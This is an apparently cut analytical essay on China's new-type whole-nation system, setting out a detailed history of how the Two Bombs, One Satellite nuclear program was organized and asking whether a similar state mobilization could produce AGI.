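# China's new-type whole-nation system, the Two Bombs, One Satellite program, and a possible Chinese AGI effort

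## The question and the background it needs

The new-type whole-nation system (新型举国体制) is the Chinese Communist Party's doctrine for combining state, market and research resources to master technologies that the leadership considers essential to national power and security. It is modeled on the programs that officials later named Two Bombs, One Satellite, in which China built nuclear weapons, missiles and a satellite between the 1950s and 1970, when it was a poor country with a thin scientific base. In April 2025 Xi Jinping, the Party's general secretary, told the country's top leaders that China must make full use of the system in developing artificial intelligence, according to the state news agency Xinhua's summary of the meeting, *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025).

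Could Beijing build artificial general intelligence (AGI) the way it built the bomb, by directing the whole country's resources at one goal? Here "Beijing" means the Party leadership and the central government, and AGI means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The answer depends on how the bomb program worked and on what the new-type whole-nation system amounts to today. It also depends on the organizations that build advanced AI in China, which are mostly private firms.

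### The Party, the government and the plan

China has parallel Party and government hierarchies, and the Party's is senior at every level. A provincial Party secretary outranks the governor, and a city's Party secretary outranks the mayor. According to the Congressional Research Service's *China Primer* (2026), a short guide for the US Congress, the Party makes decisions and the government carries them out.

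About 100 million people, 7 percent of the population, belong to the Party. Its Central Committee has 205 members and meets in full at least once a year. Twenty-three of them form the Politburo, and seven of those form the Politburo Standing Committee, the country's top decision-making body. The seven also hold the other top posts. Li Qiang, who ranks just below Xi, is premier. He therefore runs the State Council, China's cabinet, which has 21 ministries and three commissions of ministerial rank.

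Johnson, in *How Xi’s ‘New National System’ Centralizes Innovation to Counter Tech Containment*, identifies the Ministry of Science and Technology and the National Development and Reform Commission, the planning agency, as the main coordinators of national technology missions. Since 2023 a Party body, the Central Science and Technology Commission, has overseen the science ministry. Naughton et al. (2023) read its creation as Xi imposing more centralized direction after several years of bottom-up experimentation. The legislature, the National People's Congress, approves budgets and plans, but its delegates come from candidate lists that the Party draws up, so it is unlikely to refuse funding for a priority that the Politburo sets. Problems can still arise when ministries, provinces and companies carry out that priority, because they have interests of their own.

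The leadership sets out its priorities in five-year plans, which China has used since 1953. The current plan, the fifteenth, covers 2026 to 2030. The government bases each five-year plan on detailed guidelines from the Communist Party's Central Committee (Harris, 2026, *Plenums and Plans in China*). The committee adopted the guidelines for the current plan, *Recommendations of the Central Committee of the Communist Party of China* (2025), in October 2025, and the legislature approved the finished plan in March 2026.

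Under Mao, plans set output targets for state factories. Today's five-year plans are looser. Ministries, local governments and companies use them as a framework for their own strategies, and the industries they feature receive preferential finance and policy support, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026). A private company has no quota to fill, but its managers can tell from the plan where subsidized finance is likely to go. DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a set of specialist comments from a Stanford University project, adds that the 15th plan is the first since the current kind of AI became popular and since the United States and its partners restricted China's access to advanced chips.

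In its guidelines, the Central Committee promises the market the "decisive role" in allocating resources but also requires Party leadership in all areas and at all stages of economic development. Officials hold to both commitments, and much of the difficulty in understanding Chinese technology policy comes from not knowing which will take priority in a given case.

### State-owned and private firms

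A state-owned enterprise is a company in which the state holds all or most of the shares. The most important ones belong to the central government and answer to the State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission (SASAC). The Party chooses their leaders. Its Organization Department manages the careers of roughly 3,000 senior officials, including leaders of state firms and universities, ministers and provincial governors, according to Asia Society's *IBB Elite Politics* (2026). Running a state company is therefore one posting in a political career. In June 2026, for example, the leadership appointed Cheng Fubo, chairman of the state aircraft maker Aviation Industry Corp. of China, as Party chief of SASAC, according to Caixin's *China Names Aerospace Veteran Party Chief of State-Assets Regulator* (2026).

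Beijing can simply tell these firms what to do. In February 2026, Zhang Yuzhuo, then SASAC's chairman, told the central enterprises to organize whole industries around AI, achieve breakthroughs in core technologies and large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots), and turn research samples into industrial products, according to a report carried by the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2026).

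A private firm's founders and investors own it, choose its chief executive, raise its money and decide what it makes, and they lose their stake if it fails. China had more than 57 million private firms in March 2025, over 92 percent of all businesses, and they contributed more than 60 percent of GDP and 80 percent of urban employment, according to official figures in Xinhua's *China adopts law dedicated to promoting private sector* (2025). Their share is smaller but growing among the largest companies. They made up 41 percent of the market value of China's 100 largest listed companies in mid-2026, according to the Peterson Institute for International Economics (2026).

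State and private firms overlap more than the definitions suggest. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (2021), an advisory body to the US Congress, found that a private firm with three or more Party members on its staff must set up a Party committee, and that many private firms welcome state-owned shareholders because this pleases regulators. Beijing has also tried to reassure private owners. Xinhua reported that a law in force since May 2025 covers fair competition, access to finance and the protection of firms' rights. The difference between state and private firms still matters for a national mobilization, because a private founder can weigh the terms of an assignment against the danger of refusing it, whereas the head of a state firm accepts because the next job depends on it.

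### AGI, frontier labs and compute

Definitions of AGI vary, and the one given above is close to common usage. *Summary of Spotlight on Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), defines AGI as software that matches or exceeds human cognitive ability on most tasks.

The Chinese term 通用人工智能 can mean AGI, but Chinese writers usually use it to mean broadly capable AI, without the comparison to human thought, so translating it as "AGI" can mislead readers. For that reason, a CSET translator rendered it "general purpose AI" in another document. A Chinese official who calls for progress in 通用人工智能 may have in mind a better chatbot for factories. Company statements are not much clearer. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* quotes Wu Yongming, chief executive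 of the internet company Alibaba, calling AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal. But according to Geopolitechs' *What is AGI*, a commentary on Chinese technology policy, firms often have no shared internal definition of AGI, and remarks like these frequently reflect the speaker's personal view.

A frontier AI lab is an organization that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the best current level. The best-known American labs are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Private Chinese examples include DeepSeek and Alibaba's AI division.

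Compute means the chips and computing time that a lab uses to train and run its models. A model learns during training, when the chips process enormous quantities of text and other data and gradually adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights. The total work is the number of chips, times the speed of each, times the share of that speed the lab manages to use, times the duration. Suppose a lab has 10,000 chips that can each perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, and that it gets 40 percent of that in practice. In ninety days it completes about 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. With chips half as fast, it would need 20,000 chips or 180 days to do the same work. A lab can therefore partly make up for slower chips by buying more of them or training for longer, but this takes more electricity and engineering work, and a larger cluster loses time because more chips have to exchange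 data. The lab also needs the same chips to serve customers and to run the many smaller experiments that precede a big training run.

Compute is scarce because chips can't be copied the way published methods and released model weights can. Advanced chips come from a handful of factories, and since 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the best AI chips and the equipment for making them. These chips are therefore a chokepoint technology, one that China must import and that foreign governments could cut off. Xi's April 2025 speech called for concentrated effort on high-end chips and basic software. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society, in DigiChina's *Forum* on the speech, read this as a direct response to what the leadership probably sees as an existential threat.

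Chinese scientists describe the shortage in similar terms. *Historic breakthroughs and great challenges in intelligent computing technology*, a short survey by the computer scientist Li Guojie (2025), lists how to overcome it among the questions of general concern in his field. Some of the problem is distribution. According to ChinaTalk's *AI Proposals at ‘Two Sessions’*, Kou Gang, a professor and government adviser, complained in March 2023 that China's computing centers were busy in some regions and underused in others, with no way to shift work across provincial borders. Kou also called high-quality data a bottleneck, whereas Xi two years later called China's data resources abundant. Both may be right, since a country can have plenty of data but little that is clean enough to train on.

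Skilled researchers are the other scarce input. Much of the knowledge needed to train a frontier model is never published, such as which mixture of data works or how to notice early that an expensive run is going wrong. People learn this on large training runs, which only the few labs with a lot of compute can carry out, so a shortage of chips also slows the growth of expertise. Xi's speech called for AI education at every stage of schooling. That will produce more graduates, but it takes years and does not replace experience with large runs. Researchers can also resign or move abroad.

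Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues that these constraints on the industry, together with Beijing's policy focus, have Chinese developers racing for other kinds of progress.

### One Chinese term and its English versions

The doctrine is consistently called 新型举国体制 in Chinese. 新型 means "new-type", 举国 means "the whole nation", and 体制 means "system" or "institutional structure". The "new" distinguishes it from the old whole-nation system, the Mao-era practice of concentrating the planned economy's resources on a few state goals.

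English translations of the name vary, so a reader can meet it several times without recognizing it. The official translation of the October 2025 guidelines uses "the new system for mobilizing resources nationwide", which hardly looks like a name, and Xinhua (2022) used the same words in its report on Xi's speech to that year's Party congress. Geopolitechs' *China's plan for the next five years (2026–2030)*, an unofficial translation of the guidelines, uses "new nationwide system". University of California researchers, including IGCC (2025), prefer "whole-of-nation".

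| English wording | Where it appears |
|---|---|
| new system for mobilizing resources nationwide | Official translations: CPC Central Committee, Xinhua |
| new structure for leveraging national capabilities | CSET translations, including that of Xinhua on the April 2025 meeting |
| new national system | Johnson |
| new whole-of-nation system, or new-style whole-of-nation system | IGCC; Naughton et al. |
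| new nationwide system | Geopolitechs |
| new whole state system | Academic work that DigiChina cites |

All of these are 新型举国体制. "New-type whole-nation system" is clumsy, but it follows the Chinese closely and keeps the echo of the older system.

### The argument by analogy

The case for expecting a Chinese AGI from a national mobilization has a simple form:

1. Mobilization built the bomb.
2. AGI is like the bomb in the ways that matter.
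3. So mobilization can build AGI.

People in China assert both premises. Jiang asserts the first in *科技举国体制在“两弹一艇”研制中的实践、特点与启示*, an article from inside the nuclear industry on how the whole-nation system worked in developing the atomic bomb, the hydrogen bomb and the nuclear submarine. Jiang argues that the country's scientific base was weak, that the system made up for this by mobilizing researchers nationwide for a single campaign, and that the lessons apply well beyond weapons. Zhu Songchun, who directs a state-backed AGI institute in Beijing, is a prominent advocate of the second premise. ChinaTalk reported that he proposed in March 2023 that China raise AGI to the level of Two Bombs, One Satellite.

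Americans make a similar comparison with the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that produced the first atomic weapons. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI. A translator's introduction to Rong and Hu's *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (2025), an article from the Chinese military's newspaper, begins with this recommendation. Some outside observers wonder whether China is already hiding a similar project. Geopolitechs attributes this speculation to a lack of information.

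The first premise is that China got the bomb because it mobilized, and would otherwise have got it later or not at all. In the second, "the ways that matter" are the features of the task and of the country that allowed mobilization to succeed. The argument therefore depends on AGI resembling the bomb in how it is made. Zhu's comparison is about how much AGI would matter to the country that had it, which bears on whether a government would want to try. "Mobilization" also covers two different practices. The bomb came out of a planned economy in which the state employed nearly every scientist, while any AGI effort would run through the new-type system, with its markets and private companies. The conclusion is only that mobilization *can* build AGI, which leaves open whether Beijing is trying to and whether it would get there before the American labs.

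## How the Two Bombs, One Satellite program was run

The Two Bombs, One Satellite mobilization lasted a little over fifteen years. On 15 January 1955 an enlarged meeting of the Party's Secretariat decided to build an atomic energy industry, and on 24 April 1970 China put its first satellite into orbit. The leadership changed how it ran the work twice in that time, first when the Soviet Union stopped helping and again in 1962, when a group of fifteen senior officials took charge.

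### Soviet help and how it ended

Mao Zedong wanted nuclear weapons because he expected the United States to threaten China with them. The China Project's *The story of China's first atomic bomb* traces the decision to the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1954–55, when such threats convinced him that China needed its own bomb to be safe. He had called the atomic bomb a paper tiger in 1946, but *Between Aid and Restriction* (Shen and Xia, 2012), a study based on Chinese and Russian archives, argues that he said so partly to reassure his followers. After Mao made the remark, the head of the Party's secret service began recruiting Chinese scientists abroad, especially specialists in rockets and nuclear energy.

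Sixteen days after the decision, Premier Zhou Enlai told the State Council that China was far behind and would use Soviet technical help to catch up (*Address by Zhou Enlai at the Plenary Session of the Fourth Meeting*, 1955). The nuclear physics institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the state's main research organization, had opened five years earlier with about a dozen researchers. In April 1955 Moscow agreed to supply the institute with a research reactor and a cyclotron, which accelerates particles for experiments.

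The agreement covered only peaceful uses. China's first national science plan, for 1956 to 1967, put atomic energy first among its twelve research priorities, also officially for peaceful uses only. Chen (2025) writes in *Tackling crucial scientific and technical research tasks guaranteed by national system*, a history in the Academy's journal, that the bomb was implicit in the plan and that "peaceful use" was the public wording. A new ministry, known from 1958 as the Second Ministry of Machine Building, ran the nuclear industry.

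Soviet aid then grew. The Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, counts six nuclear accords between 1955 and 1958, covering matters from uranium mining to the training of Chinese physicists. The October 1957 agreement went furthest. According to the Nuclear Museum, an American institution, the Soviet Union promised China a short-range missile and a prototype atomic bomb under this agreement, and in June 1958 a Soviet delegation came to Beijing to explain how to make a nuclear weapon.

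Shen and Xia think Nikita Khrushchev was this generous in exchange for political support, while other historians have credited his faith in world revolution. When he first offered nuclear help, in October 1954, he was fighting for control of the Soviet government and wanted Mao on his side. In June 1957 rivals in Moscow almost removed him, Mao quickly backed him, and Khrushchev made the offer of weapons within months. The timing supports Shen and Xia's explanation, which also accounts for how soon the help ended once Khrushchev was secure.

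In the summer of 1958, without consulting Moscow, China shelled Jinmen, an island held by the government on Taiwan. It then failed to hand over a captured American Sidewinder missile that Soviet engineers wanted to study. Khrushchev concluded that Mao was too belligerent to have nuclear weapons. In June 1959 the Soviet leadership wrote to Beijing refusing to provide technical data on the bomb, and by August 1960 the last Soviet nuclear advisers had gone home. The weapons institute in Beijing had put up a building in under three months for the promised model bomb and its drawings, which never arrived.

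China based its next step on what the Soviets had already delivered. Either highly enriched uranium or plutonium can fuel a bomb, and China had been building a production line for each. Most of the main equipment was in place at the uranium enrichment plant near Lanzhou, in the northwest, but at the plutonium reactor workers had only dug the foundations and poured the concrete base. The nuclear ministry therefore suspended the plutonium line and concentrated on uranium, according to JPRS's *Selections From 'China Today'* (1988), a US government translation of China's official nuclear history.

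In July 1959 Zhou passed on the leadership's decision to start from scratch and produce a bomb in eight years. The project took the code name 596, after the year and month of the Soviet refusal. It then ran into the famine that followed the Great Leap Forward, Mao's failed campaign for rapid industrialization. In 1961 and 1962 senior officials disagreed about whether to continue the project.

### The Central Special Commission

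A ministry in a planned economy could command its own factories and institutes. The nuclear ministry also needed instruments, mining crews, doctors and physicists from organizations outside its authority. At first, the Party's top leaders personally ordered those organizations to provide them.

The Chinese Communist Party Central Committee's *Decision with respect to Several Issues Concerning Strengthening Atomic Energy Industrial Infrastructure* (1961) ordered the transfer of 86 senior researchers and engineers to the nuclear ministry, along with 14 factory directors, mine directors and Party secretaries, by October of that year. The coal ministry had to give up an experienced shaft-sinking team, the electric power ministry had to give up a technical school, and the national trade union federation had to give up a large sanatorium. Planners were to hand over several instrument and machinery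 factories and tell others to serve the nuclear ministry first. The health ministry was to send it about 30 senior physicians, and all of the nuclear ministry's freight was to travel as military transport.

An order like this dealt only with the shortages its drafters knew about in July 1961, so the ministry had to go back to the top leadership when another shortage arose.

In 1962 the ministry proposed a "two-year plan" to test a bomb in 1964. Luo Ruiqing, the vice premier responsible for defense industry, then proposed a special commission to see the work through. Mao approved on 3 November and added a note that everyone must cooperate. The Central Special Commission had 15 members: Zhou, seven vice premiers and seven officials of ministerial rank. At its second meeting, on 29 November, it ruled that the atomic bomb came first among advanced weapons. The Central Committee did not issue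 the formal order creating the commission until 14 December.

Jiang, the nuclear-industry writer, stresses that the commission had executive power. Its membership helps explain how it could use that power. Li Fuchun ran the State Planning Commission and Li Xiannian the finance ministry, so the men who would have to release the materials and money for a decision were present when it was made. A small office housed in the government's defense industry office handled daily business.

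Three episodes show how it worked.

- *People.* The weapons institute needed more specialists as it moved from theory to design. The commission approved the transfer of two professors, a senior engineer and some 126 other engineers, technicians and skilled workers from their existing jobs.
- *Construction.* The weapons base in Qinghai, on a plateau more than 3,000 meters up, needed another 100,000 square meters of buildings in 1963. Following a decision at the commission's second meeting, a deputy director of its office called in the ministries for construction, railways, communications, electric power and telecommunications, together with the army's engineers. Each took on a share of the work.
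- *Materials.* In January 1963 the nuclear ministry reported that its uranium mines had fallen into difficulty. In March the commission issued eight decisions that dealt with the most urgent problems.

The deadline came from the nuclear ministry. The commission held other organizations to it by checking their progress and moving people, materials and money when they fell behind.

It is harder to tell how often the commission had to overrule anyone. Jiang writes that people hardly ever bargained over an order and that someone told to report today did not wait until tomorrow. He is a former Party official at a nuclear plant, and his account has the tone of a tribute. Cheung (2025), in *China's Competitive Model for Strategic Science, Technology, and Innovation Development*, describes a fragmented bureaucracy that mobilization had to contend with. The creation of the commission fits Cheung's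 account better, since ministries that always cooperated would probably not have needed fifteen of the country's most senior officials to make them cooperate.

According to Chen, the commission concentrated on nuclear weapons until the atomic and hydrogen bombs had worked. Zhou then returned the power of approval to the nuclear ministry, gave two defense bodies a share of the supervision, and moved the commission on to strategic missiles and satellites. Cheung's description of the commission as overseeing every project in the program therefore became true only over time. The commission lasted a long time for an emergency body. Its members were still discussing nuclear weapons priorities with scientists in 1978 and 1979, according to NDU Press (2015), the publisher of the US National Defense University. Cheung regards the Party's 2023 science commission as a near return to the same arrangement.

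### One task from start to finish: enriching uranium

Natural uranium is less than 1 percent uranium-235, but a bomb needs uranium enriched to more than 90 percent. The Lanzhou plant used a Soviet method called gaseous diffusion, in which pumps push a uranium gas through porous membranes and the lighter molecules get through slightly more often. Each pass enriches the gas only slightly, so the plant needed several thousand machines in series, all clean and airtight.

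According to JPRS, an eight-member committee surveyed eleven possible sites for the nuclear plant in four provinces over the winter of 1956–57. The best one already belonged to an aircraft plant, which had spent two years preparing it. The two ministries involved agreed to give it to the nuclear plant, and the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, approved the transfer. Soviet engineers in Leningrad led the preliminary design, and a Chinese group worked alongside them. China took on whatever it could do itself. The railway ministry was responsible for a bridge, Gansu province's power bureau was responsible for part of the grid connection, and workers came from 21 provinces.

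The Soviet Union was due to ship the diffusion machines by the end of 1959, so the main hall had to be ready by then. When Chinese officials began to suspect that Moscow would break the agreement, the site's managers concentrated everything on that building. They finished it on 18 December 1959. Soviet specialists judged it too dirty for the equipment and thought cleaning would take a month or more. The plant sent in more than 1,400 people, who cleaned for 24 hours, and the first machines were in place by 27 December. The rush made sense because Moscow could not hold back machines that were already in Lanzhou. The official history ends the episode with a banquet and toasts to Mao Zedong Thought, which is reason to treat its dialogue with some caution.

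The Soviets would not take Chinese apprentices at their own diffusion plant, so in 1958 China began building a diffusion laboratory in Beijing, where visiting Soviet experts taught the future staff to run the equipment. By mid-1960 Lanzhou had 595 key people with a basic grasp of the technology. On 3 August the last Soviet specialists left the site, after burning some of the technical data, and took more home.

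In January 1961 a deputy minister, Yuan Chenglong, moved to the plant for a long stay. More than twenty teams inspected it and found 1,395 problems. The basic design was sound, but some important components had never arrived, so the State Council divided the job of making them among several ministries. The Soviets were also supposed to supply the uranium gas for the first runs. Two research institutes made it instead on small improvised lines while builders kept working on the proper factory, an approach people at the time called "riding a donkey while looking for a horse."

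The Soviet start-up schedule was too slow for the two-year plan the leadership had approved, so the plant's theorists worked out another. The staff would start the machines in nine groups and begin drawing off the product once the fifth group was running, half a year earlier than under the Soviet schedule. A panel of outside specialists examined the scheme, the nuclear ministry approved it, and the Beijing laboratory tested a doubtful part of it on a small chain of machines. According to the new calculations, the uranium would reach 90 percent enrichment on 14 January 1964. It reached that level on the predicted day, and operators opened the valves to collect it at 11:05 that morning. Mao wrote "very good" on the ministry's report.

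Few of these decisions went as high as the commission. The ministry and the plant made most of the technical choices. They could change a schedule or reorganize a building site quickly because an official with the power to approve it was usually close by. Yuan, for one, lived on site. They depended on the rest of the country mainly for supplies. Eighty-one industrial units in 22 cities provided more than 400,000 instruments, devices and components, and 237 factories put the plant's orders ahead of their other work.

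### The five armies

Jiang divides the participants into what Chinese writers call the five armies of science and technology. For the atomic bomb alone he counts 26 ministries and commissions, 20 provinces, and more than 900 factories, research institutes and universities.

| Group | Main work | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial ministries | Building plants, making equipment and materials | The First Ministry of Machine Building used nearly 300 enterprises and over 30 institutes to develop nuclear equipment |
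| Chinese Academy of Sciences | Research, and trained people for everyone else | Its atomic energy institute transferred 914 technical staff between 1959 and July 1965 |
| Universities | Training, with some research | Tsinghua University worked on a process for extracting plutonium |
| Defense institutes | Weapons tests and military requirements | An institute founded in 1963 ran the nuclear tests |
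| Localities | Land, food, power, labor and local factories | Qinghai put a vice governor in charge of resettlement and supplies for the weapons base |

The industrial ministries did the largest share of the work. Liu Jie, the nuclear minister, called the First Ministry's contribution decisive. The chemical industry supplied hundreds of products, and even the coal industry lent miners. Jiang contrasts this with the Manhattan Project, in which the American company DuPont was slow to agree to build a plutonium plant. The contrast is weaker evidence of Chinese factories' enthusiasm than he implies, because DuPont, as a private company, was free to refuse.

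Sources differ on how many of the Academy's institutes took part. Jiang counts more than 20, while Chen counts more than 30, with over 300 projects. At first the nuclear ministry just assigned them research topics, which worked poorly when the scientists did not know what a result was for. Nie Rongzhen, the marshal in charge of defense science, said in 1961 that the Academy, the nuclear ministry and the defense ministry's missile academy must unite their efforts. From then on, the ministry's engineers told the institutes about their technical problems and worked out a plan with them. Institutes set up special laboratories for the most important work, while their existing groups kept the long-range theoretical work that involved no secrets.

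Concentrating on a few goals meant stopping or cutting back other work. Work on nuclear power stations and on medical and agricultural uses of radiation stalled or shrank. The nuclear submarine project, begun in 1958, was dropped from the construction plan in the early 1960s, and only a small design team remained. The commission revived the project in 1965, after the first bomb had worked.

### The scientists

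In 1999 the government gave medals to 23 scientists and engineers for their work on the program. At least 18 of them had studied at foreign universities, about half of those in North America and most of the rest in Western Europe. Only one, the aerospace engineer Sun Jiadong, had studied in the Soviet Union. Qian Xuesen, who led the missile work, trained at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the California Institute of Technology. Qian Sanqiang, the head of the atomic energy institute, had worked at the Curie laboratory in Paris and returned to China in 1948, according to a biography from Tsinghua University Press.

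There were few such leaders. The atomic energy institute had 377 research and technical staff at the end of 1956, of whom 19 were senior specialists back from abroad. By the first half of 1960 it had 1,884 staff with higher education. Most were young people who had trained in China, some at the institute. More than 130 scientists and younger staff also went to work at a Soviet-led nuclear institute in Dubna, near Moscow, including Zhou Guangzhao, who later checked the theory behind the first bomb.

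The state assigned people to work on the bomb instead of advertising posts. Jia, Ying and Liu (2022) call this method "appointing generals and assigning troops" in *“点将配兵”与重大突破*. The leadership picked a scientist for a task, then gave that person a team and resources. After the Soviet refusal, for example, it made Wang Ganchang, Peng Huanwu and Guo Yonghuai, three well-known specialists in physics and mechanics, deputy directors of the weapons institute in Beijing. None of them had done research on an atomic bomb before. It assigned other scientists to work under them, such as Deng Jiaxian, who had a doctorate from Purdue University and helped lead the theoretical work.

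The institute's managers reorganized it to suit each stage of the work. In October 1960 they merged 13 laboratories into six, each covering one field, so that small groups could concentrate on the hardest problems. When the work moved on to design and manufacture at the end of 1962, they reorganized it into departments for theory, experiment, design and production. The theorists worked in poor conditions, at first using hand-operated and electric desk calculators in shifts around the clock. They later got priority on the Academy's 104 computer, then the fastest in China. They considered two types of bomb and chose the more advanced one, implosion, in which explosives compress the nuclear material. They chose it partly because it needed less uranium, which Lanzhou was struggling to produce.

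### The tests

China exploded its first atomic bomb on 16 October 1964, on a 102-meter tower at the Lop Nur test site in Xinjiang. The yield was equivalent to 22 kilotons of TNT, about the same as the bomb the United States dropped on Nagasaki. American analysts had expected a plutonium device but learned from the debris that it used uranium. Mao had decided to go ahead only the month before, despite intelligence suggesting that the United States might attack the nuclear sites. The test came five years after Zhou announced an eight-year target.

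China tested delivery by missile on 27 October 1966, launching a Dongfeng-2 with a live nuclear warhead, which exploded as planned. On 17 June 1967 it tested a hydrogen bomb of 3.3 megatons, 150 times as powerful as the first device. The satellite, Dong Fang Hong I, followed in April 1970 and made China the fifth country to reach orbit with its own rocket.

The record that Chinese accounts mention most often is the time between the country's first atomic bomb test and its first hydrogen bomb test. Jiang puts it at two years and eight months, compared with four years for the Soviet Union, four years and seven months for Britain, seven years and four months for the United States, and eight and a half years for France. The comparison somewhat overstates China's speed, because Qian Sanqiang had set up two groups at the atomic energy institute to study the hydrogen bomb in the early 1960s, well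 before the first atomic test. The program was still very fast. France, which also came late and knew that a hydrogen bomb was possible, took three times as long.

### A name from 1999

The government coined the name "Two Bombs, One Satellite" only in 1999, the year of the medals. In the 1950s, according to Shen and Xia, people spoke of "sophisticated weapons" or "new national defense technology". The name came after American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999. Cheung describes the crash weapons program that followed the bombing as a revival of the older model.

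The Chinese word for "bomb" in the name, 弹, also covers missiles, so the two "bombs" are a nuclear weapon and a ballistic missile. Jiang instead uses "two bombs" to mean the atomic and hydrogen bombs, and adds the nuclear submarine, which the official name leaves out although the same commission directed it. The program was several projects with different ministries and timetables, although the name makes it sound like one.

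All 23 medals went to scientists and engineers. Liu Jie, who ran the nuclear ministry, did not receive one, and neither did Wang Chengshu, a physicist on the panel that approved Lanzhou's new start-up schedule. The tens of thousands of laborers who built the test site, some of them prisoners, received none either. Two of the men honored, Yao Tongbin and Zhao Jiuzhang, had died in the political violence of 1968.

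The official "Two Bombs, One Satellite spirit" includes self-reliance, which is a fair description of the years after 1960 but leaves out a great deal of Soviet help before then. John Lewis and Xue Litai's *China Builds the Bomb* (1988) is still the standard account in English. The Publishers Weekly review summarizes their view that Soviet help was critical at the beginning, but that the Chinese did most of the work without it. Soviet engineers designed the Lanzhou plant that enriched the uranium for the first bomb, and the plant used machines that the Soviet Union had shipped before withdrawing its help.

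## Why the program succeeded and what it cost

Writers on the program usually attribute its success to one of five things: the socialist system's power to mobilize, a commission that outranked the ministries, a strict choice of priorities, Soviet help, or scientists trained abroad. China had all five, so the history of the bomb alone is not enough to determine how much each contributed. Other Mao-era projects are more useful because several had some of the same advantages and still failed.

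### Five explanations

Jiang gives a full version of the official explanation, which is socialist mobilization. Planners broke the two-year plan into tasks and assigned each one to a ministry or factory, which then had to decide who would do it, how, and by when. More than 2,000 organizations in 24 provinces worked on the nuclear submarine, which had over 46,000 pieces of equipment. Staff worked day and night in freezing or scorching places without asking for overtime pay or hardship allowances. Jiang attributes this to an age when people put the collective before the individual.

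Capitalist countries have run projects in much the same way, however. Li and Yu (2023), of Fudan University, group Two Bombs, One Satellite with the Manhattan Project and the Apollo moon program. They write that such projects typically had a single clear goal, people or organizations clearly responsible for it, and managers who were not constrained by economic cost. China also used this approach beyond the bomb program. Liu Jiejiao, Liu Bingbing and Wang Xuye (2024) treat 1949 to 1977 as one period of centrally organized, task-led research. If China ran its big research projects this way for almost thirty years, the method cannot explain why some worked and others didn't. Jiang partly concedes this when he recommends bringing back the Central Special Commission to fix weak coordination at the top, poor sharing of resources and low efficiency in today's defense industry, which the state still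 owns.

Lu Feng and He Pengyu of Peking University attribute the program's success mainly to that commission. In a 2021 article in the Chinese journal *Management World*, they argued that China completed its major tasks by giving them to special institutions with power over the ordinary ministries. Their sequel, *The New-Type System of Nationwide Mobilization* (2024), calls the whole-nation system a "task system", which the political leadership uses to pursue a major change through special institutions. If they are right, central planning was one of the obstacles to building the bomb rather than the reason for its success, because each ministry had its own plan to fulfill and little reason to give its best engineers to another.

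The record supports Lu and He for the last two years before the test. Even Jiang, who credits the whole system, writes that the commission settled problems that neither the nuclear ministry nor the defense science commission could solve. But when Mao approved the commission in November 1962, the main hall at Lanzhou had been standing for almost three years, the weapons institute already had its theorists, and the ministry had drawn up the schedule that the commission later enforced. The commission probably brought the test forward by some years, but it can't account for the earlier work that made a 1964 test possible.

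Cheung puts selectivity first among the program's attributes. China was poor and had only a rudimentary scientific base, so the leadership gave major funding to a handful of projects, mostly for nuclear deterrence. Under guidelines from July 1958, quoted in *Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?*, officials were to concentrate people, materials and money on nuclear weapons and let the country's other reconstruction projects take second place. The leaders kept to this even when it meant shelving the submarine. Selectivity also made the commission workable, because fifteen busy officials can follow one or two projects closely but not fifty. *Whole-of-Nation Innovation* (Groenewegen-Lau, 2024) raises this objection to China's current priorities, which by one count cover about 50 technologies.

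In the summer of 1958, though, the same leaders were also trying to double China's steel output. Until the famine forced them to cut back, they were selective about very little besides advanced weapons. Choosing a few goals also works only if other factors make them achievable.

Soviet help brought the goal much closer. Shen and Xia conclude that it gave China a comprehensive nuclear industry, and that its withdrawal was a significant setback but came far too late to stop the program. China built the hydrogen bomb without foreign help, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), so its physicists could design an advanced weapon by themselves. But the enriched uranium for it came from a plant of Soviet design. Western sources helped too, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Chinese Nuclear Program* (2018). Even so, the bomb would have come later without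 the Soviets, though nobody can say by how much.

The argument that the program succeeded because of foreign-trained scientists is strong for its leaders but weaker for everyone below them. Jiang points out that Nobel laureates worked on the weapons of nearly every other nuclear power, whereas China had very few eminent returnees and many young people. Yu Min, a central figure in the design of the hydrogen bomb, had studied only at Peking University. But the returnees taught and led the younger scientists, so it makes little sense to credit one group over the other.

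A better objection is that Chinese semiconductor research had returnees of similar quality, yet China's chip industry fell far behind. Huang Kun had a doctorate from Bristol, Wang Shouwu from Purdue, Xie Xide from MIT and Lin Lanying from the University of Pennsylvania.

### Mobilizations that failed or stalled

In 1958 Mao set out to double steel output to 10.7 million tons in a single year. Local officials put tens of millions of people, mostly peasants, to work, many of them at small furnaces in villages. The government announced that the country had beaten the target, but about 3 million tons of the metal was too poor to use. Crops rotted in the fields because the people who should have harvested them were making steel.

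The steel drive involved far more mobilization than the bomb program and had Mao's personal backing, but it lacked an honest measure of its results. Local officials counted the tons and reported them to superiors who wanted high numbers. The economist Xu Chenggang (2024), in an essay on the origins of the Cultural Revolution, the political campaign Mao began in 1966, treats the suppression of dissent as part of the Great Leap Forward. He argues that the Leap left China highly centralized in politics but highly decentralized in administration and the economy. By the time of the Cultural Revolution, local governments had long controlled more than 90 percent of state-owned assets. An engineer who knew that the steel was useless had good reason to keep quiet, and no central office could inspect all the furnaces. At Lanzhou, whether the uranium was 90 percent enriched did not depend on what anyone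 in Beijing hoped to hear. The people running the machines there had also spent years learning how, while the peasants at the furnaces had nobody to teach them.

Semiconductors had a more promising start. The historian Wang Zuoyue regards Two Bombs, One Satellite as an important product of the 1956 science plan, which also made semiconductors an urgent task. Chinese researchers made a transistor that year and an integrated circuit in 1965, about seven years after the first American one.

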